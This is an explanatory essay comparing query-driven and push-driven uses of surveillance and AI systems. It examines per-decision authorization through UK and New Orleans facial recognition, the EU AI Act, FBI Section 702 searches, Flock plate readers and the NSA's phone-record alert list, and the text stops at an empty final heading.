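# Per-decision authorization when AI systems alert or act unasked

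## What is the difference between asking an AI system and being alerted by it?

Per-decision authorization requires separate, deliberate human permission for each use of a system or each action it takes. Many oversight rules in policing, medicine and computing take this form, and the people who wrote them usually pictured a person starting the process, such as an officer running a search, a doctor ordering a test or a user typing an instruction. AI systems that watch continuously and send alerts, or that start work by themselves, operate without anyone taking such a step each time.

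Two police cases show the difference. The UK government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) describes a case in South Wales in which a man followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. Officers ran CCTV images, including some from the bus, through a face search and arrested the man within 48 hours. *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (2025), a Marshall Project newsletter article that draws on reporting by The Washington Post, describes how officers in New Orleans, from 2023, received alerts without having to submit a photograph. A network of 200 facial recognition cameras, put up by residents and businesses, fed video to a nonprofit called Project NOLA. When the cameras detected someone on a wanted list, officers who had downloaded the group's app received a notification with a location.

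### The five steps of a use

Both cases rest on the same technique, the comparison of one face with stored faces, and both can end in an arrest. They differ in how they begin. Any use of such a system breaks into five steps:

1. **Trigger:** the event that starts the use, which may be a person's request, a timer, a match or the system's own judgment.
2. **Scanning:** the system goes through data.
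3. **Output:** it produces something, such as a list of similar faces or an alert.
4. **Human response:** a person checks the output, acts on it or ignores it.
5. **Effect:** something happens to someone, such as a stop, an arrest, a treatment or a payment.

In South Wales, the trigger was a request from officers who had a crime, an image and a reason to look, and no scan would have run without it. In New Orleans, the cameras were already scanning before any officer had thought about the passer-by. The match itself was the trigger, and an officer became involved only at the human response. The order of the steps also changes, because a search scans after someone triggers it, while a live system scans continuously and occasionally produces a trigger.

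In New Orleans, people had earlier mounted the cameras and supplied the list, and officers had installed the app. Those choices concerned the system as a whole, and none of them was a decision to look for this particular person at that place and time.

A use is query-driven when a person starts it by asking the system about a particular case, and push-driven when the system starts it by sending an alert or taking an action without a request at that moment. *Aurora* (Abadi, Carney and colleagues, 2003) drew much the same distinction for database management systems (DBMSs). It described conventional databases as "human-active, DBMS-passive", because they store data and people query it. Software that monitors soldiers' heart rates or stock prices is instead "DBMS-active, human-passive", because its job is to alert people when something abnormal happens. The paper's concern was technical, since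 the databases of the day could not handle more than a few triggers per table and large-scale monitoring needed a new design. The label "human-passive" fits the start of a use better than the rest of it, since an officer who has just received an alert may have a good deal to decide.

Starting a use and permitting it are separate acts, although they are easy to confuse in a query-driven use. Someone who submits a photograph has already decided to do so, and a rule-maker can attach conditions to that act, such as requiring the officer to give a reason or the crime to be serious enough. In a push-driven use, no one submits a query, so permission has to be given at another point. A person may approve what follows each alert, or may give a standing authorization, which is permission given once, in advance, for a whole class of later uses or actions.

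### From a single question to an unrequested action

Asking an AI system and being alerted by it differ in degree, and the design of Aurora helps explain why. Aurora handled one-off questions and continuous monitoring with largely the same machinery. A one-off query worked like a continuous one that began a set time back in the stored data and ran until someone disconnected it. If nobody did, it kept producing output that nobody had requested at that moment. The scale has five positions, and what humans have chosen differs at each.

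In a **single query**, a person chooses the subject, the moment, the purpose and the data. "Single" refers to how each use starts, and such queries can be frequent. UK police run more than 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database alone. One query can also cover many people. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, a Texas Law Review article on the camera hubs that US police call Real-Time Crime Centers, describes analysts who can find every white van, or every man carrying an umbrella, and trace them back in time across a city's cameras.

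**An alert can be a saved query that repeats.** Someone writes the query once and leaves it running. In an example from Abadi and colleagues, a chemical plant's operator gets an alert if a sensor has gone out of range more than twice in the last 24 hours. A human has chosen the sensor, the limit and the count, so only the time of the alert is left open. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of AI systems that offer help unasked, take the same view of a timer that a user sets in advance. The machine starts the interaction, but the user's rule has already determined when. The weakness of this arrangement is that the authorization can go out of date. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that run continuously, points out that an action someone authorized last week may no longer be permissible today, and the trigger will still fire unless something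 checks.

**A watchlist of named targets.** A watchlist is a list of people, vehicles or numbers that a system continuously looks for. Humans choose who or what goes on it, and usually where and for how long the system looks. They do not choose which passer-by will set off an alert, or when, and the system compares everyone who passes with the list.

An AI system can alert people to a pattern of behavior without being given a named target. The UK Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) gives the example of software that analyzes people's movements on live CCTV at a known suicide hotspot and alerts a police station when someone repeatedly paces the area. Humans choose the place and the pattern, but they cannot choose the person in advance. The alert would be of little use if they had to, because its purpose is to find a stranger in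 time to help.

Alerts vary in how much of the pattern a human has specified. The Texas Law Review article gives the example of police who want to catch whoever is dumping waste along a river and set an alert for trucks on the banks. Any officer could explain that alert in a sentence. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organization, objects to algorithms from the license-plate-reader company Flock that pick out suspicious travel patterns. It argues that they may direct suspicion at innocent people whose journeys happen to fit, and that the public cannot inspect their logic or error rates. This is a critic's account, but a learned pattern does leave less for humans to specify, and their only choice may be which product to use. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* also reports early tests in which researchers gave doorbell-camera footage to several language models and asked whether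 it showed a crime and whether to call the police. The answers varied from model to model, so two cities with different suppliers could get different alerts from identical events.

When an AI system acts unasked, the case furthest from asking it a question, no person responds between its output and the effect. An AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools and accounts) might detect that a user's project has stalled and take the next step itself. The user has chosen only to install the agent, give it access to certain accounts and perhaps set limits.

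Some cases are intermediate. Flock Safety's *Amplified Intelligence*, a marketing piece, contrasts today's detective, who runs search after search, with one who arrives in the morning to find vehicles already linked, related cases flagged and next steps suggested. The system has done work overnight that the detective used to request, but it has not yet affected anyone, and the detective may discard the file. Health care has another intermediate case, the just-in-time adaptive intervention. As Tang and colleagues describe it, designers fix the decision times and the options beforehand, and a rule that varies with context determines whether to intervene.

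The scale also combines two things that can vary independently, how much humans have specified in advance and whether a human stands between the output and its effect. A thermostat turns on the heating without a command, which puts it at the far end of the scale. Yet *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) observes that its threshold determines beforehand whether, when and how it will act, so its operation requires no further judgment. When a learned model issues an alert, by contrast, a person decides what to do about an event that no person defined. A rule-maker concerned about the lack of advance specification may therefore do nothing about the lack of human review, or the reverse.

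### The UK's three police modes

British police use facial recognition in three ways, and official documents describe each in enough detail to list its steps.

| Step | Retrospective | Operator-initiated | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Police submit an image after an event | An officer photographs someone they have already engaged with | A passing face resembles one on the watchlist |
| Scanning | The image against custody photographs | The photograph against custody photographs | Every passing face against the watchlist |
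| Output | A list of similar images | A possible identity | An alert to officers nearby |
| Human response | A trained operator checks the results, then an investigating officer reviews any match | The officer on the spot weighs the result | An officer on the ground decides whether to engage |
| Possible effect | Further investigation, arrest | Identification, medical help, arrest | A stop, arrest, safeguarding |

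Retrospective facial recognition is the oldest of the three, and forces across the UK use it. Live facial recognition had reached 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales by March 2026, according to POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology research. Operator-initiated recognition is a phone app. In December 2025 the government listed South Wales and Gwent as the two forces using it. By November 2026, 100 officers of London's Metropolitan Police were trying it out, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026).

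The phone app is triggered in the same way as the retrospective search, by an officer who has picked out one person and wants to know who that is. Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* reports that officers typically use it when someone refuses to give a name or seems to have given a false one. The app looks like live recognition because it works within moments on a person standing in the street. So whether a use is query-driven or push-driven does not depend on whether the images are stored or live.

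A request to an AI system may not be a good one just because a person chose to make it. Big Brother Watch found that black and Asian people accounted for almost a quarter of the app's uses in South Wales, against 7% of the population. This compares the people scanned with all residents, rather than with those whom officers had some reason to identify, so it cannot show by itself how much of the gap comes from officers' choices. The gap is still a reason to examine those choices, because each scan began with an officer's decision.

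Live recognition is push-driven and sits at the watchlist position, but it still involves a good deal of human choice. Police choose the place and hours and put up signs. They must tailor the watchlist to a policing objective, review it before each deployment and destroy it afterwards. When an alert comes, an officer assesses it, considering the person, the system and the surroundings, to decide whether to engage further. The College of Policing's *Terminology* calls this adjudication. People therefore make a decision for each deployment and each alert, but not for each face the camera scans.

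The government's factsheet states that facial recognition "is not automated decision making", because officers and trained operators always decide what to do with a suggested match. This accurately describes the procedures for all three modes, but it covers only what people do after a match. It does not distinguish a match from a search an officer requested from an alert the officer did not ask for.

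A search, like an alert, can involve many people with no connection to the crime. The Police National Database, for example, holds over 16.5 million facial records, by POST's count. The Home Office acknowledges that facial recognition intrudes both on people whose images are in a database and on people who walk past a camera. Its consultation deliberately asked about purposes and circumstances without separating the three modes, and it later set out its plan for a dedicated law and a watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

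New Orleans, by contrast, tied its rules to the search. In 2022 the city council passed an ordinance that limited police use of facial recognition to specific violent crimes and required oversight by trained examiners at a state facility. Those guidelines, as The Marshall Project put it, "assume it's the police doing the searching", but the officers who received alerts on their phones had not searched for anyone. It is unclear how rules tied to a request apply when no one has made one.

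## What does requiring a person to start each use achieve?

The New Orleans rules took effect when an officer decided to search. Rule-makers often choose that moment, in policing as in medicine, where a test usually begins with a doctor's order, because a deliberate request can protect people in several ways at once. It has six possible functions:

1. Someone needs a reason before anyone looks.
2. The request picks out one subject, such as a face, a name or a license plate.
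3. A particular person makes it and can answer for it afterwards.
4. It leaves a record of who looked, when and for what.
5. It takes effort, which limits how many requests people make.
6. It gives someone else, such as a supervisor or a judge, the chance to refuse.

Requiring a person to start each use ensures only that someone makes an effort and chooses a subject. Any other benefit depends on what people build around the request. Suppose an officer deliberately searches for a name in a database that has no log, no field for a reason and no supervisor review. Nobody could have stopped the search, and nobody can find out later who made it or why.

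### What a push-driven system removes

A push-driven system removes the effort of searching by hand. Once police have switched on a live facial recognition camera, comparing another face with the watchlist takes no officer time, so the number of comparisons depends on how many people walk past. Police can still reduce the number of comparisons or alerts by running the camera for fewer hours, shortening the watchlist or requiring a closer match before an alert goes out. But someone has to decide on those limits, whereas the tedium of searching by hand keeps the number of searches down even if nobody sets a limit.

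The individual reason and the single subject also disappear, at least while the system is scanning. Police who put a wanted man on a watchlist have a reason to look for him, but none to look at the other people who pass the camera. When software watches for a pattern of behavior, police have no prior reason to look even at the person who sets off the alert.

A push-driven system can keep the responsible person, the record and the chance to refuse, but each takes a different form. A police force can name one officer who answers for the watchlist and another who answers for what follows an alert. The record may improve, since software can log every alert automatically, including those that officers ignored, but the record will not contain a reason for looking at a particular passer-by, because there was none. A senior officer can refuse the whole deployment, and an officer on the street can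 decline to act on an alert, but no one can refuse the scan of one face.

How much is lost depends on how well these functions work when a person does start the search.

### Article 26(10) of the EU AI Act

Article 26(10) of the EU's AI Act relies on nearly all six. It covers "post-remote biometric identification", which includes retrospective facial recognition. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, police who use such a system in a targeted search for someone suspected or convicted of a crime must request authorization beforehand, or without undue delay and within 48 hours. The authorization must come from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and subject to court review.

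Each use must stay within what is strictly necessary to investigate a specific offence. Police must document each use in the case file, which regulators can ask to see, and must report on their use every year. If the authority refuses authorization, police must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use. The article also forbids untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of a crime or a particular missing person. Police also may not make a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output.

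Under the 48-hour allowance, a refusal may arrive after the search. The officer may still remember a name after the data is deleted. The allowance still preserves part of the safeguard, because the officer knows when searching that an outside authority will read the request.

A larger gap comes from an exception that lets police make the initial identification of a potential suspect without authorization, as long as they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The search in South Wales, where officers had CCTV of an attacker and wanted a name, would probably fall under this exception if it took place in an EU country. Identifying someone in a crime scene image is also the most familiar use of the technology, so many ordinary searches may go ahead without an outside check, although police must still document them. There is a sensible case for the exception, because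 an unidentified attacker may strike again and an image of the attack already provides most of the justification a judge would want. Member states may pass stricter laws.

The rule does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, the duties now apply from December 2, 2027. (Live recognition by police comes under Article 5, which has its own authorization rule.) Evidence on whether such rules work therefore has to come from elsewhere.

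### FBI searches under Section 702

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the country without a separate court order for each person. This includes their calls and messages with Americans. FBI staff can search the Bureau's share of the collection for an American's name, phone number or email address, which officials call a US person query. The person searching must be looking for foreign intelligence, must have specific facts that make finding it reasonably likely, and must design the search to avoid returning other material unnecessarily.

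These searches became much rarer between 2021 and 2024, while the FBI, its overseers and Congress changed both the rules and the software.

| Year | Reported searches about US persons | Main changes during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | Section 702 data left out unless the user opts in; a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more; reasons in the user's own words |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Advance approval for searches about politicians, journalists and other sensitive subjects |
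| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties for repeated negligence; reasons required before the search runs; a lawyer's approval for every batch |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Approval for every search about a US person; an audit of all of them |
| 2025 | 7,413 | No major change to the approval rules |

The 2021 figure comes from Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, an article by critics of the searches. The 2022 figure comes from a government summary, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), and the later counts are from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). Most of what the public knows about the reforms comes from the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025).

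The table's 2021 figure counts searches, while the later figures count distinct search terms, so a name entered ten times counts once. Just Security puts the 2022 total at about 200,000 under the old method, which is still roughly 94% lower than in 2021. The number fell a further 95% between 2022 and 2024 under the new method.

**The default setting.** FBI staff could search many databases at once, and until 2021 the software included Section 702 data unless the user opted out. The FBI chose this default so that staff wouldn't overlook a threat, but it led some of them to search Americans' communications without intending to or knowing it. The FBI reversed the default in June and August 2021. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the program, later compared three months after the change with three months earlier that year and called the new default "the only apparent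 explanation" for the drop in searches.

So an unknown but probably large part of the 3.4 million were searches that a person started without choosing to search this data. Requiring a person to start each use did not ensure that the person knew what they were starting.

A batch tool let FBI staff run many search terms under a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches. One batch covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department reviewers found tens of thousands of improper searches from batches run between 2019 and 2021. Since September 2023, when the FBI began to require a lawyer's approval for every batch, they have found two batches that failed the legal standard. Staff also ran only one batch in the autumn of 2023, compared with 51 in the spring of 2022. The drop in batches somewhat exaggerates the fall in total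 searches about US persons, because the FBI counts every term in a batch as such a search if even one term is about a US person.

The FBI first required staff to give a reason for their searches in 2019, but they could pick one from a drop-down menu after running the search and before opening the results. In 2021 the court doubted that a menu choice amounted to a statement of facts, and that autumn the FBI made staff write the reason themselves. Some then found ways to read the results without entering a reason, including one employee who labeled an American as a foreigner. In 2023 the FBI began requiring the reason before the search.

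About 9.4% of reviewed FBI searches failed the legal standard in 2021, 3.1% in 2022 and under 1% in the year from April 2024. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General thinks written reasons probably contributed to the drop, by making staff think the standard through and giving auditors something to check. It did not try to measure the effect of any single reform, because the FBI had introduced so many in a few years.

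The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024 required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each FBI search about a US person in advance, unless the search could help avert a threat of death or serious injury. The FBI let only lawyers give this approval. Over the next year, Justice Department reviewers examined 9,089 such searches and found 127 that broke the rules. Of these, 68 failed the legal standard, 37 of them only because of a mistyped search term. In 18 cases, the staff member had too few facts to justify the search.

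Requiring approval may have prevented more searches by discouraging requests than by blocking them. Searches about politicians or journalists need the FBI deputy director's approval, and Paul Abbate, who held that post until January 2025, said he had declined several. The FBI keeps no record of requests that the deputy director does not approve, so it could not supply a count. The new law cannot have caused all of the drop in 2024, because that year's count began in December 2023, more than four months before the law passed.

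Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the Inspector General that they feared the reforms were keeping staff from running searches they ought to run, and that a threat might be missed as a result. Employees spoke of "FISA jail", meaning the penalties for an improper search, and some requests about sensitive subjects waited weeks or months for an answer. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, summarizes a report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. The board inferred that the changes were deterring unnecessary searches but worried that agents had become reluctant to make proper ones. These impressions do not show how many useful searches went unmade. Agents in one field office, which requires a reason and a lawyer's approval for every Section 702 search, including those about foreigners, said they appreciated the "top cover", because someone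 else had agreed to the search and the file showed why.

### The searches that nobody counted

The totals for 2024 and 2025 leave out an unknown number of searches. In August 2024 Justice Department lawyers learned that FBI staff were using an "advanced filter function". Staff retrieving a foreign target's communications could choose a name from a list of people in contact with that target and read what that person had written. The FBI did not treat this as a query, so it did not count these searches, and Just Security reports that staff probably made them without the required approval or written reasons. The tool stayed in use until early 2025, and a court opinion that March revealed it, according to the Brennan Center, an advocacy group that has criticized the searches. The Justice Department told the court that it lacked the historical data to judge whether the searches were proper.

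This weakens the claim that the 2024 law succeeded, because reviewers examined only the 9,089 searches that the FBI had labeled as queries about US persons. It matters less for the earlier drop, which came immediately after the new default, although no one has established how long the tool had been in use. The American Prospect (2026) reported in May that the court, in an opinion that was still classified, had since ordered agencies to redesign their filter tools to comply with the query rules.

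Choosing a name from a list can expose the same messages as typing it into a search box. The requirements for approval, a reason and an audit applied only to actions classed as a "query", so none took effect when the FBI classed the action as filtering. An automatic alert list at the National Security Agency had earlier avoided a court's limit on searches in a similar way.

Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but collection has continued. The court authorizes collection for a year at a time, and the law lets each authorization run its full term, according to McDaniel (2026) in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. The Brennan Center calculates that the latest authorization, from March 2026, should last until March 17, 2027. In mid-November, Congress had not settled whether to revive the law through the annual defense bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and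 the warrant dispute* (2026).

Part of the disagreement is about who should be able to refuse a search. FBI lawyers now approve their own colleagues' requests, and civil liberties groups want a judge to do it. The House of Representatives rejected that idea in 2024 by a single vote. Officials used to object that warrants would overwhelm the courts, but Just Security replies that this is harder to argue when the FBI reports only a few thousand searches a year. It adds that a judge would relieve agents of some of their fear, because an agent with a weak case would be refused rather than disciplined afterwards. The government argues for renewal on the basis of the program's value. McDaniel reports that, according to officials, more than 60% of the president's daily briefing draws on Section 702 material. That figure supports collecting foreigners' messages more directly than it supports searching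 them for Americans without a warrant.

### License-plate searches

American police also search license-plate camera records, and the checks on each of these requests have been weaker. Flock's more than 120,000 plate readers across the country photograph every passing vehicle. An officer has to enter a purpose to search for where a car has been.

In June 2025 Flock introduced a tool that was supposed to block searches made for impermissible purposes, such as abortion-related searches in states that prohibit sharing that data. The ACLU (2026) reports that officers soon found the software accepted "investigation", or even "hehehe", as a reason. Flock then replaced the text box with a drop-down menu, which let officers pick an acceptable reason whether or not it was true. It also added an optional field for a case code, and announced in August 2026 that every search would require one. A case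 code could be a better check than a phrase, but only if somebody compares it with a real case. The ACLU's examples show that the text box was easy to defeat, but the ACLU, which campaigns against Flock, does not say what proportion of searches had empty or false reasons.

Some officers have used the system to stalk people. Dozens have recently lost their jobs, been arrested or been disciplined in other ways for searching Flock's records for personal reasons. Such a search can still have several of the features meant to make a request safe. An officer who looks up a former partner's car has chosen one subject, used their own account and left a record. Naming a single subject protects everyone else, but it doesn't protect a person the officer chose for a bad reason.

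The record helps only if someone reads it. Flock says its auditing software, which flags unusual searches, has led to more officers being caught misusing the system. The ACLU wants an independent test, and answers that nobody can tell whether the software finds 95% of these officers or 5% without knowing how many there are.

A push-driven system would prevent some of this misuse, because officers who only receive alerts from a list that other people maintain cannot look up a former partner on impulse. Anyone who can add a plate to the list could still misuse the system, and that misuse may be worse, because one entry would keep producing locations without further searches.

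A plate-camera search can also have more than one subject. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found that police had used Flock cameras at least hundreds of times to look for people by description, with entries such as "person on skateboard".

### Friction and stated purposes

Requiring a person to start each use is an imperfect baseline for judging systems that alert or act unasked. Before 2021, a person started every FBI search, and large numbers of those searches were still improper.

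The two cases also suggest that software steps that make a search harder to run matter more than a stated purpose. The FBI had required a reason since 2019, yet reviewers still reported serious violations in 2020 and 2021. The steep fall came after staff had to select the data deliberately. The format of the reason seems to have mattered little. The FBI replaced a menu with free text because the court distrusted the menu, and Flock did the reverse because officers typed nonsense. The more important difference is that an FBI lawyer now reads the reason before the search can proceed, whereas Flock's software accepted almost anything.

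The comparison is rough. Between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI employees ran Section 702 searches in the year after the 2024 law, overseen by a court that had threatened their authority to do so. Few police departments face comparable scrutiny. The FBI also introduced free-text reasons within months of changing the default, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate completely.

Push-driven systems can include only part of this friction. Their designers can leave out a sensitive database or a category of target unless someone deliberately adds it, as the FBI did with Section 702 data. But they cannot make each scan take a person's time and thought, because no person carries it out.

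## How did an automatic alert list escape a court's limit on searches?

Almost two decades before lawyers discovered the FBI's filter tool, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, was using software to check Americans' phone records every day in a way a court had forbidden. The court had set a condition for searching the records, but for more than two years the NSA applied it to only some of its searches.

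From May 24, 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court let the NSA collect phone companies' call records in bulk. Each record gave the numbers involved and the time and length of the call, but no names and no conversation. Nearly all the records concerned people nobody was investigating. A judge explained in the court's *Order* (2009) that this would ordinarily be reason enough to refuse. The court had agreed because officials swore that the analysis was vital and needed the data in bulk, and because they proposed strict limits on access.

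The main limit required access to begin from a known phone number for which there was reasonable, articulable suspicion of a link to a terrorist organization named in the court's orders. NSA officials decided whether a number met this standard. Analysts could then list every number that had been in contact with the approved number, called a seed, then the contacts of those numbers, up to three steps from the seed. If each number had 75 contacts, three steps would take in more than 420,000 numbers. One approval exposed the calls of a great many people, so their protection depended mostly on the choice of seed.

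### How the alerts worked

The alert list was a watchlist of phone numbers. The NSA built it before the court's first order to help staff decide which records to examine first, and adapted it afterwards. Its main purpose was to detect contact between foreign terrorism suspects and people in the United States. Before the September 11, 2001 attacks, the NSA intercepted seven calls from one of the hijackers to a safe house in Yemen without realizing he was in San Diego.

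The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009), filed with a sworn declaration by the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, describes the process:

1. Phone companies delivered new call records every day.
2. Before the records entered the database that analysts searched, software compared the numbers in them with the alert list.
3. If a foreign number on the list had been in contact with any US number, or a US number on the list with any foreign one, counterterrorism staff received an alert.
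4. If an official had already approved the listed number, software could go on to trace its contacts through the stored records.
5. If nobody had approved it, the tracing did not start, and a supervisor considered whether the number met the standard.

On January 15, 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list (about 11%) had met the standard. The software was therefore checking new records against almost 16,000 numbers that the court's condition ruled out. NSA staff were already targeting many of these numbers under a separate power to intercept foreign communications, and considered the rest relevant to terrorism. But Alexander acknowledged that the list included numbers that staff had assessed and found not to meet the standard.

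### The meaning of "archived"

The court's orders allowed "access to the archived data" only from a number that met the standard. At the NSA, "archived data" normally meant records stored in the databases that analysts used, not records still being processed. On this reading, the limit applied only when someone or something traced contacts in the stored data, so it did not cover the daily comparison, which used records that were still arriving. An NSA lawyer approved procedures along these lines on May 25, 2006, the day after the first order, and added a reminder that the standard applied to archived data.

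The judge wrote that this interpretation "strains credulity". It was hard to see why the court would want such an important protection to depend on which database held a record. The NSA also decided where to put incoming records and when to archive them, so it could have avoided the limit altogether by examining records before filing them, which would have made compliance "merely optional". The NSA's own application also counts against its reading. It had asked to "obtain and maintain an archive of metadata" for carefully controlled searches, and "archive" there seems to mean the entire collection.

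Government lawyers conceded that the orders had not authorized the alert list as the NSA ran it. Alexander added that the lawyer's approval was unsurprising, because the NSA used similar procedures for its other intelligence collections. The judge replied that, if so, the underlying cause was the decision to treat these records like any others, rather than a misunderstood word. The NSA's later review of the whole system supports the judge's explanation. In the Department of Justice's *Report of the United States* (2009), filed that August, government lawyers accepted that the NSA had in several instances handled the records like its other collections, without enough regard for the court's special conditions.

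### Did the second check answer the objection?

The NSA's best defense was that an alert did not give access to the stored records. The NSA could trace contacts only from an approved number, and it kept a separate register of approvals to enforce this. Between May 2006 and early 2009, it sent other agencies 275 reports based on such tracing, 31 of which began with an automatic alert. Its review found no reports based on tracing from an unapproved number. The alerts themselves went only to the NSA's counterterrorism staff.

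Without this second check, an alert on an unapproved number could have led straight to the calling records of thousands of people. The check resembles the officer's decision after a live facial recognition alert.

It did not answer the court's objection, though, because the court had required suspicion before access and the alert list reversed that order. Staff learned from an alert that a particular number had been in contact with someone in the United States. At first the system hid the US number from analysts, but in January 2008 the NSA began showing it to help them prioritize their work. From then on, analysts could see which American number had been in contact with a target that nobody had approved.

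The alerts also influenced which numbers staff assessed. In one case, an unapproved number set off an alert. A supervisor then found that it met the standard, and the tracing that followed gave the FBI 11 new numbers. The court's rule required the NSA to make that assessment before comparing the number with the records, though the supervisor may well have been right and the lead may have been useful.

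A court might have accepted some version of this design, particularly the one that hid US numbers. Alexander conceded that the NSA's inaccurate descriptions had kept the court from judging the matter for itself.

### What the NSA told the court

The NSA first described the alert list to the court in August 2006, in a report supporting renewal of the program. The NSA wrote that staff assessed each foreign number and left off any that failed the standard. It said US numbers were on the list because the court had approved surveillance of them or because they had been in direct contact with an approved foreign number. The NSA gave much the same account in every later report until December 2008.

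The NSA also misreported the size of the alert list. It told the court that the list held 27,090 numbers as of November 2008, but it had taken that figure from a separate register that contained only approved numbers.

The error began with an NSA lawyer who misunderstood the process. He asked colleagues to check that everything in his draft was "absolutely true", and nobody corrected it. Alexander said that the reviewers had never fully agreed on what the terms in the report meant, and that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. His declaration names at least five people who knew, or may have known, about the unapproved numbers and were on the distribution list for the reports, though they may not have read them. Alexander found no sign that anyone had meant to deceive the court. The judge did not rule that anyone had, but found that the failure had prevented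 the government and the court from stopping daily violations for more than two years.

The NSA and the Justice Department had earlier chances to find the problem. In April 2006 the NSA's inspector general suggested that the court's order explicitly describe the alert process, but staff did not adopt the idea. Later that year the same office studied the program's controls and concentrated on searches of the stored records, after staff had told it that every number on the alert list was approved. Justice Department officials attended at least eight oversight sessions, but NSA records do not show anyone raising the issue. Justice Department lawyers learned of the problem on January 9, 2009, when they asked at a briefing how the alerts worked.

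Alexander explained that overseers had almost always focused on whether analysts followed the standard when they traced contacts. Unlike the New Orleans ordinance, the court's order restricted access by either a person or software, so it covered the alert list. But the NSA's staff thought of access as something an analyst did by hand, and the agency's tools and audits reflected that assumption. The order's broad wording was not enough to correct it, and the word "archived" gave it some support. An order that named the alert list, as the inspector general had suggested, would have been harder to misread.

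### Searches that analysts did not know they were making

Manual searches also broke the rule. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts queried the phone records "without being aware they were doing so", using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. The NSA suspended their access, retrained them and changed the search tool so that analysts had to select these records deliberately. The FBI made a similar change to its Section 702 searches in 2021.

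The change did not stop unapproved searches at the NSA. One analyst had not installed the new version and searched with five unapproved numbers. Between December 2008 and January 2009, two more analysts used 280 unapproved numbers, apparently with the new step fully in place. Asking analysts to select the data can show them what they are about to search, but it does not check whether they may use the number they type.

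In February 2009 the NSA found a second automated tool that had broken the rule since May 2006. It showed analysts whether a number appeared in the agency's records and how active that number was. Analysts could run the tool directly, but more often another program ran it. In those cases, a person's request triggered a search the person may not have known about, so this use is neither clearly query-driven nor clearly push-driven.

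The judge concluded that violations had been so frequent and systemic that the access limits had "never functioned effectively". On March 2, 2009, the court let collection continue but barred the NSA from searching the records for intelligence unless the court approved each case. The only exception was for an imminent threat to human life, and the government then had to notify the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day.

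### The repair

The NSA's first attempt to fix the alert list failed. In mid-January it changed the software to delete alerts from unapproved numbers and began building a new list, but staff loaded the wrong list. The agency wasn't sure that every number on it qualified, so it shut the process down on January 24. Two days later it restarted the alerts using other intelligence collections instead of the phone companies' records.

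On February 20 it made two more lasting changes. Technicians removed the digital certificates that gave automated tools access to the main database for tracing contacts, which cut off the second tool and any others like it. They also installed software called the Emphatic Access Restriction. Before any search ran, whether requested by an analyst or another program, the software checked for the starting number in the register of approvals and blocked the search if the number was not there.

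In tests, the block allowed searches from approved numbers and stopped searches from unapproved ones. The NSA had rushed the block into service after two days of testing, so it ran the full set of tests again the following week. An audit of system logs from March to June found only manual searches by authorized analysts. The block did not cover one separate database, but the Department of Justice reported that an audit had found no improper searches there.

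The judge had been skeptical of software remedies because the earlier change to the search tool had not prevented hundreds of violations. The block was stronger because it did not rely on an analyst to notice anything, but it did depend on the register being correct. The NSA's review found that staff had marked about 3,000 US numbers as approved without the required legal review, which was meant to ensure that the suspicion did not rest solely on activities such as political speech. The block would have let all of those numbers through. The NSA withdrew the approvals in early February 2009.

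### Automated queries after 2009

The court let the NSA resume approving numbers itself on September 3, 2009, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Granting the Government's Motion to Amend* (2014). Any new automated process needed advance approval from both the Justice Department and the court.

The court gave that approval on November 8, 2012. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Primary Order* (2014) sets out the terms. Software could search the phone records without an analyst's request as long as it started only from approved numbers, a condition the old alert list had violated. The software also had to check that each number's approval was still valid, since approvals now expired after 180 days for numbers that Americans were thought to use and after a year for others.

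The new terms restricted later searches much less than the first one. The software would copy its results into a "corporate store", which trained staff could search for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, starting from any number. The order also exempted access to these results from its requirement to keep an auditable record. A person with no suspected link to terrorism could end up in the store by being within three steps of someone who had one, and an analyst could then search for that person directly.

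The NSA never put the process into use. A court document quoted in emptywheel's *Omaha! Omaha! The Alert That Won't Alert* (2014), a national security blog post, shows that the agency still could not make it work for technical reasons. In February 2014, at the government's request, the court began approving each number itself and cut the tracing from three steps to two. On March 28 the court dropped its permission for automated queries, according to emptywheel's *NSA Tried to Roll Out Its Automated Query Program* (2015). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, which summarizes court cases, notes that from then on only an analyst could start a search.

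## What happened when police face searches became live alerts?

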